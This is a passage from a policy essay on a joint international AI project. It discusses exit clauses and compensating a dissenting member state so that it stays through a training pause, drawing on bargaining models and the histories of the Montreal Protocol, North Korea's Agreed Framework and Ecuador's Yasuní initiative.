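Strict exit rules might discourage governments from joining. Helfer argues that a right to leave works like insurance. Because a state can stop if cooperation turns out badly, more states are willing to ratify the treaty, and they may accept deeper commitments. For example, a member that knew it could leave might agree to put all its frontier training into the joint project instead of half.

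The same right also lets states leave later, or threaten to, whenever keeping their promises becomes inconvenient. Their partners expect this and invest less in the arrangement. A long notice period is one compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on Koremenos and Nau to argue that the wait protects each member from sudden opportunism by the others while preserving its own freedom to leave.

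Daßler and his co-authors explain why smaller states in particular might insist on an exit clause. In their model, a core group controls the votes and can adopt policies that benefit it at the expense of weaker members. Suppose a small state gains 10 units from joining, then loses 12 because of a policy the core adopts. It is now worse off than if it had stayed out, so it leaves. Because the state can leave freely, the core has to keep the loss to 10 or less. If it could not leave, the loss would have no limit, and a state that foresees this may refuse to join. In their data on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, which fit the model, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where each has a veto.

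Weighted voting in Forethought's project would give the United States a majority, so the other eight founders would probably ask for a right to withdraw. They would have good reason to, since the freedom to leave is also their safeguard against a reckless training run.

But a right to withdraw is less attractive as insurance if one member's exit harms the rest. Daßler and his co-authors distinguish between benefits that an organisation can reserve for its members and benefits that everybody shares. Exit does little harm to cooperation over the first kind but undermines cooperation over the second. An AI project would provide both. If D leaves, the others can stop sharing profits and models with it and are not much worse off, but they would still be exposed to any catastrophe it caused.

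The treaty could therefore set separate exit rules for the business side of the project and the limit on outside training. A member might leave the business side on a few months' notice and recover part of its investment, but the limit would continue to bind it until any pause had ended and for a year afterwards. Canada could still protect itself against a reckless majority by withdrawing its money and staff. It would lose only the freedom to train frontier models alone, which it could hardly do anyway.

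Strict exit terms would suit most of the founders, but a country with its own computers might refuse them. Helfer notes that such terms keep out states that are less serious about complying. That is useful in many treaties, but a government that never joins an AI project can train models throughout a pause as freely as one that has left. If strict terms kept out a country with many chips, that country could train during a pause, which the terms were meant to prevent.

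Strict withdrawal terms may also lead members to apply pressure by breaking the rules instead of threatening to leave. Helfer points out that a permissive exit clause gives a lawful way out to governments that would otherwise break the rules habitually. Without one, a dissenting member could stay and reduce its compliance step by step, as Iran did. Helfer expects open violation to be more damaging to a government than a threat to leave, because it invites sanctions, so prohibiting withdrawal would probably deter some governments and push others into noncompliance.

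### Whether a great power would keep to the rules

Finke assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to obey an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Recent arms control history supports this assumption. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, without using the withdrawal clause. A notice period does not delay a government that stops complying but remains a party to the treaty.

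Aarne and Petrie give a more hopeful estimate, using a simple model of two rival blocs. They assume that each bloc values winning an AI race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that a bloc that breaks the agreement first has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. A perceived catastrophe risk of about 10 per cent could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. But a government that opposes a pause may well think the risk is lower.

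For the United States, the technical controls would matter more than the legal ones. Forethought intends the kill switches and split weights mainly to guard against an American takeover of the data centres. These controls might not work forever, since American engineers would be working in the buildings and American companies design most of the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state could gradually escape such controls by making its own chips without them, although no country yet has the whole supply chain at home.

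The other members may need only a delay. If American engineers took 14 months to bypass the locks or replace the machines, leaving would not help Washington train during a twelve-month pause, but if they took six weeks, the locks would hardly affect its decision whether to leave. Nobody has published a reliable estimate, and the members could learn a good deal by paying engineers to attempt the work before signing.

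Washington would also have to accept the locks. It has the best outside option of any founder, so it would give up the most by agreeing and could most easily refuse. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats withdrawal clauses as one way for states to set how hard it is to leave, and examines the concessions they make to reach agreement with a rising power. To get a switch that works on American soil, the smaller founders might have to make concessions of their own, such as a guaranteed supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

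## Paying dissenting members to stay through a pause

Members that can't stop a dissenting government from leaving may still be able to pay it to stay. A side payment is money, access or another benefit that members give a government for accepting a decision. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay describe one such payment between two trading rivals in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2008 that American cotton subsidies broke its rules and harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. In an AI project, the members that wanted a pause would pay the dissenting member to give up months of training.

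### The bargaining range

In the invented example, D values staying through the pause at $40 billion and leaving at $60 billion, so it needs at least $20 billion to stay. Without a deal, A, B and C would continue training at a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, but if D stays through the pause, the risk falls to 2 per cent. If they together value each percentage-point reduction at $10 billion, they would pay up to $40 billion, so the bargaining range is $20 billion to $40 billion. A payment of $30 billion would leave A, B and C $10 billion better off in total and give D $70 billion instead of $60 billion.

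The most that A, B and C would pay D to stay depends on what they would do without a deal. If pausing without D carried a 5 per cent risk, they would pause and let D leave. Paying D would then reduce the risk by only three percentage points, so they would offer at most $30 billion.

| Risk if A, B and C pause without D | What they do if there is no deal | Most they would pay D |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Continue training, at 6% | $40bn |
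| 5% | Pause without D | $30bn |
| 4% | Pause without D | $20bn |
| 3% | Pause without D | $10bn, which is less than D needs |

D's minimum can change too. The $20 billion figure assumes that D would otherwise leave. If D expects the others to drop the pause if there is no deal, its alternative is a project that keeps training, which it values at more than $60 billion. If that project is worth $70 billion to D, its minimum rises to $30 billion. A, B and C could bring the minimum back down by showing that they would pause even without a deal, because D would then have to compare the offer with leaving.

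Kennard and her co-authors prove more generally that if two governments know each other's alternatives and can pay any amount, they always agree on the policy with the greatest combined value, and bargaining power affects only the size of the payment. Without payments, the stronger side gets more of the policy it wants. In the example, D's threat prevented a pause that was worth $40 billion to the others and would have cost D less than that. With payments, the pause goes ahead, and D's bargaining power affects only how much it is paid.

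### Doubts about whether D would leave

A, B and C may not know whether D would really go. As before, if they put the chance of its exit at *q*, the risk of pausing without a deal is 2 + 5*q*. A payment that made D certain to stay would remove 5*q* points of risk, worth $50 billion × *q*. (Above a *q* of 0.8 they would rather continue training, so the value stops rising at $40 billion.)

If the other members think D is as likely to leave as to stay, they will pay it up to $25 billion, which is more than the $20 billion it would accept. If they put the chance of an exit at 30 per cent, they will pay only $15 billion, and D will leave if its threat is serious. They will pay D's minimum only if they put the chance at 40 per cent or more.

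Kennard and colleagues find the same difficulty in their model. A government that can't see the other side's outside option makes an offer that keeps those with poor alternatives but loses those with better ones. They also find that allowing payments can make a breakdown more likely. A government that loses little by giving way on policy may make a more generous offer when it can't use money instead. For example, a majority that could easily shorten its pause by two months might keep D by doing so, but might lose D if it insisted on the full twelve months and offered too little money.

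### What to offer besides money

Ministers might struggle to defend paying a government that had tried to block a safety measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other incentives that researchers have suggested for attracting countries to an AI treaty, including shared benefits and joint research. Similar incentives could help keep a member in a joint project.

| Offer | Loss it could make good | Drawback |
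|---|---|---|
| Extra equity | Future revenue | May bring votes that D can use against the next pause |
| Access to existing models for approved uses | Current revenue and some public services | Stops if the pause also covers deployment |
| Paid safety work for idle staff and chips | Wages, running costs and some prestige | Keeps a possible defecting programme in practice |
| A guaranteed share of computing when development resumes | D's place in the project, and part of its security | Depends on a promise about the future |

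Equity would suit a government that mainly feared losing profits. If the project were worth $1 trillion, a 2 per cent stake would cover D's $20 billion. Because Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity, members might prefer to give D non-voting shares, like those that companies could buy. Non-voting shares would still give D a financial interest in ending the pause early.

While training is paused, the project would still have the models it has already tested, and D's hospitals and manufacturers could use them cheaply. Scher and colleagues' much stricter agreement makes a related exception for safe AI with specific purposes, such as self-driving cars.

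Paid safety work differs from the other offers because the payers also benefit from it. Gan calculates that if a follower matched the leader's safety research during a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. In a separate bargaining example, reducing the risk by the same proportion extends the time for which both countries would accept the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Gan chose the values in that example for illustration, so the result is not a forecast. The other members would also have to check what D's engineers were doing, since a data centre that can test a large model can probably train one.

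Money may not make up for some losses. If D's defence ministry believes that a hostile state will overtake it during the pause, extra profits won't reassure it. Forethought proposes promising countries in good standing that the members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That might reassure a government that fears its partners, but it wouldn't protect against a rival outside the project. A leader who has promised voters national supremacy in AI may be just as hard to compensate, although hosting the project's safety laboratory might help.

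Kennard and colleagues describe a related limit. If one side is about to become much more powerful, the other may prefer to break off cooperation now, and the rising side may be unable to afford a large enough payment to prevent this. A, B and C could face the same problem if D expected them to come out of the pause with a decisive lead in AI.

### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

No court or police force can make a government stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to give it a reason to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studies which treaties can do this. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In one model, Barrett solves for the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. In another, countries face the same decision repeatedly and can renegotiate,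 so the threat of punishment deters a country only if the others would not prefer to forgive the offender. Both models suggest that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A simplified case, separate from the example of A, B, C and D, shows why. Ten identical countries can each give up 10 units to pause. Each pause gives all ten countries, including the one that pauses, 4 units of added safety. A country that pauses alone therefore has a net loss of 6 units. If three pause together, each gains 12 units for the 10 it gives up. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then gain only 8 units each and stop pausing, and the country that left would gain nothing.

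A fourth country has no reason to join. It already gets 12 units of safety without pausing. If it joined, it would get 16 but lose 10 by pausing, for a net gain of 6. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain a net 30 units if all ten paused.

The three members could pay the fourth to join. Each gains 4 units when the fourth pauses, so each could contribute 2 and still benefit, and the fourth would then lose nothing by joining. But this larger agreement would be unstable, because each payer would have 4 units and could get 12 by leaving while the other three kept pausing. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett concludes that where countries must enforce a treaty themselves, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation it can sustain.

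Payments add little among similar countries but often help among dissimilar ones, according to Dong's survey of earlier models in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*. D is very different from A, B and C because they want the pause and it does not, and this difference is why a bargaining range exists.

The free-rider problem still affects the three members that pay. If they share the benefit of a full pause equally, each gains about $13.3 billion. Suppose D asks for $20 billion. Any two of them would be willing to cover that at $10 billion each, so each may refuse to contribute and leave the bill to the others. If D asks for $30 billion, nobody can safely refuse, because the remaining two would have to pay $15 billion each, more than the pause is worth to them. A smaller payment could therefore be harder to finance than a larger one. A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing each member's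 share in advance.

Barrett also argues that payments work best alongside penalties, and that payments make it fairer to threaten a poor country with sanctions. Payments and penalties can partly replace each other. If A, B and C could cut the value of leaving from $60 billion to $45 billion by ending AI-related trade with D, they would need to pay D only $5 billion to stay.

### The ozone fund of 1990

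The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined payments with penalties. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosols. By June 1990 its 60 or so parties accounted for more than 90 per cent of production and use, but China and India had not joined. They had over a third of the world's population and were beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers.

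At a meeting in London that month, the parties agreed to create a fund for developing countries. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives its size as $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more when other countries joined. The United States would pay a quarter of the initial sum, about $13.3 million a year. Britain offered at least $9 million in total, rising to $15 million if other major users joined.

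The fund would pay "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying minus any savings. The parties listed examples, including converting factories, buying patents, retraining workers and leaving equipment idle. An AI project could use a similar list, and idle equipment would probably be the largest item.

The same agreement kept pressure on countries that stayed out by requiring parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from them, starting in 1990, and exports to them, starting in 1993. Developing countries had some protection if the promised money did not arrive. A recipient could report that it was unable to comply, and the other parties could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the report. The committee that ran the fund had seven seats for rich countries and seven for poor countries.

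India's delegate said in London that the new text met many of her country's concerns, and she and the delegate from China, the other holdout, promised to recommend it to their governments. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, China announced at a meeting in June 1991 that it would join, and the parties there raised the fund to $200 million. India joined a year later.

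The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade bans, which would have cut China and India off from suppliers and customers. The parties had also promised help with replacement technology. Barrett thinks the payments mainly changed the problem, because rich countries now had to be held to their promise to pay as well as to their own cuts. The timing still suggests that the money mattered, because both countries had stayed out of the original treaty even though it already threatened non-members with trade bans.

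Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the help with technology for much of the treaty's success, but argues that other treaties can't simply copy it. Copying it would be especially hard for an AI project. Even $240 million is less than a hundredth of the $30 billion in the invented example. Factories could also replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, but a paused project would have no substitute for the frontier models it did not train.

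### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to see two sites it wanted to keep closed. It suspended the notice on 11 June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to stay in the treaty and freeze its existing reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plant that could extract plutonium from their fuel. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two modern reactors by a target date of 2003, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Bomb material is harder to obtain from reactors of this type. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a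 year until the first new reactor was ready. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors, estimated at more than $4 billion.

The deal compensated North Korea for the electricity it gave up. The United States also promised to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against the country.

Each side then gave the other reason to complain. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of the US Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and disputes over funding delayed some of the oil deliveries. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, with help from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network.

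American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002. The consortium stopped the oil shipments the following month, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Supporters of the deal can point out that the plutonium plants stood idle under inspection for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. A payment that worked for eight years would be more than long enough for an AI project that needed a twelve-month pause. But the freeze did not give North Korea a lasting reason to do without nuclear weapons, as its 2006 test showed.

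The payment also covered only some of the ways to build a bomb. An AI project might make the same mistake if it paid D to stop large training runs but left it free to work on more efficient training methods. D could take the money and come out of the pause needing far fewer chips for training.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

Ecuador asked other countries to pay it not to drill for oil, and it received very little. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave 846 million barrels, a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. He asked for $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to a Convention on Biological Diversity summary. Contributors would have had 13 years to pay, Amazon Watch reported, and the United Nations Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in August 2010.

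By July 2013 the international and national funds held about $12 million. The initiative's manager said that offers would bring in $336.7 million if they all materialised, less than a tenth of the target, according to Ecuador Times' *Ivonne Baki informed to the Assembly about the Yasuní ITT initiative* (2013). Correa ended the scheme the following month, with $13 million in cash and $116 million in pledges by Amazon Watch's count. The cash was about 0.4 per cent of the target.

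The price alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. Spread over 13 years, $3.6 billion is about $277 million a year. Governments budgeted $510 million for the ozone fund in 1994–96, or $170 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund. But the ozone treaty assigned each rich country a share, whereas contributions to Ecuador were voluntary. Every government would benefit from the lower emissions whether it paid or not, so each could wait for the others. Ramón Sánchez (2025), in *The Yasuní‑ITT Initiative*, also blames fear of setting a precedent. A government that paid Ecuador might expect similar offers from other countries with oil under their forests.

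A joint project would have an easier task, because three governments can agree on shares more readily than the whole world can. But they would need to agree before the vote on the pause, because D would have little reason to accept a fund that its partners only hoped to fill.

Ecuador's later history also raises doubts about the price. Before the scheme ended, polls showed that about 90 per cent of Ecuadorians wanted to leave the oil in the ground. Drilling began in 2016, but in a referendum in August 2023 about 59 per cent of voters chose to stop it, without any promise of foreign money. Correa's government needed the revenue, while many voters evidently cared more about the forest. In a dispute over an AI pause, D's finance ministry might similarly ask for far more than its parliament or public would accept.

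### Repeated threats and inflated claims

A government that receives $30 billion for accepting one pause may object to the next, and its partners may copy it. If C saw the payment to D and demanded the same, A and B would face a bill of $60 billion for a pause worth $26.7 billion to them. C wants the pause, so its threat would probably be a bluff, but A and B could not be sure.

The project could reduce this danger by compensating every member for the same kinds of loss, whether or not it had threatened to leave. D would then gain nothing extra by threatening to leave, unless it persuaded the others to change the formula. Declaring a payment exceptional would probably help less. The parties to the Montreal Protocol wrote that their fund should not prejudice arrangements for other environmental problems, but governments later set up climate funds for developing countries.

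Members also have reason to exaggerate their losses. D could accept $20 billion but say it needs $38 billion, and the others might pay it. The ozone fund dealt with inflated claims by subtracting savings, checking for double counting and asking an expert panel to assess what countries needed. An AI project could check claims for idle chips, wages and cancelled contracts in the same way, but no accountant could verify D's estimate of a lost military advantage.

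Kennard and colleagues suggest another way to discover what a concession is worth. The majority could offer D a choice between a twelve-month pause with a large payment and a six-month pause with a smaller one. D will prefer the shorter pause if each month of lost training really hurts it, and the larger payment if it has exaggerated. The drawbacks are that the larger payment must be generous enough to stop an exaggerating government from choosing the shorter pause, and that the majority might have to accept six months when it needed twelve.

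### Broken promises and new governments

The timing of a payment determines who has to trust whom. If A, B and C pay D $30 billion on the first day, D can keep the money and leave, but if payment is due on the last day, they may refuse to pay because they have already had their pause. Iran had a related complaint about INSTEX, the European trading company that never replaced Iran's lost oil sales.

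Monthly payments of $2.5 billion would limit the damage on both sides. If D's $20 billion advantage from leaving came evenly over the twelve months, it would be about $1.7 billion a month. Each instalment would then be worth more than the training D gave up for it, so D would always have a reason to stay. The payers could also deposit the whole sum with a bank before the pause, and the bank could release each instalment once inspectors had confirmed that D was complying. As a simpler safeguard, the ozone fund could not commit money it had not yet received.

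No payment can guarantee that a later government will keep the bargain. Suppose D elects new leaders after six months, and they value leaving more highly, at $3 billion for each remaining month. The $2.5 billion instalments are then too small, and D leaves. The others have still had six months of full pause, and they keep the remaining $15 billion.

A change of government can also end the payments, as the quarrels in Congress over North Korea's oil suggest. Money set aside in advance would be safer than money approved each year, but it would be harder to get, since a parliament would have to approve the whole sum before anyone knew whether D would stay.

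### Fixing the price before a dispute

Members could agree on compensation in the founding treaty or wait until a member objects to a pause. Waiting lets them set the payment to suit the circumstances. If the treaty fixed it at $25 billion and the value to D of leaving then rose from $60 billion to $70 billion, D would need $30 billion to stay. The fixed payment would be too small, even though the others would have been willing to pay up to $40 billion.

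But bargaining during a dispute rewards D for preparing to leave. Suppose again that it spends $5 billion on a data centre that raises its value of leaving by $15 billion. Its minimum goes up from $20 billion to $35 billion. If the two sides always settle halfway between the minimum and the $40 billion ceiling, the payment rises from $30 billion to $37.5 billion. D has spent $5 billion to gain $7.5 billion, and it also has the data centre. A payment fixed in advance would not rise in this way.

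Late bargaining also takes time when the project may have little to spare. After an alarming test result, training continues during the negotiations unless D agrees to stop in the meantime. Compensation already in the treaty would let the pause begin on the day of the vote.

Governments might also agree on fair terms more easily at the beginning, because none could be sure who would oppose the first pause. In the example, A wants a pause, but in another dispute it might be the dissenting member and would then rely on the same rules.

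The ozone treaty combined the two approaches. It fixed the kinds of cost the fund would cover, and the parties set a new budget every three years with expert advice. A joint project could write the categories of loss, each member's contribution and an upper limit into its treaty, then let a panel set the amount during the first month of a pause. The panel could price idle data centres and cancelled contracts fairly quickly. D's fear of falling behind a rival would be much harder to price, and D and the other members would probably still have to bargain over it.
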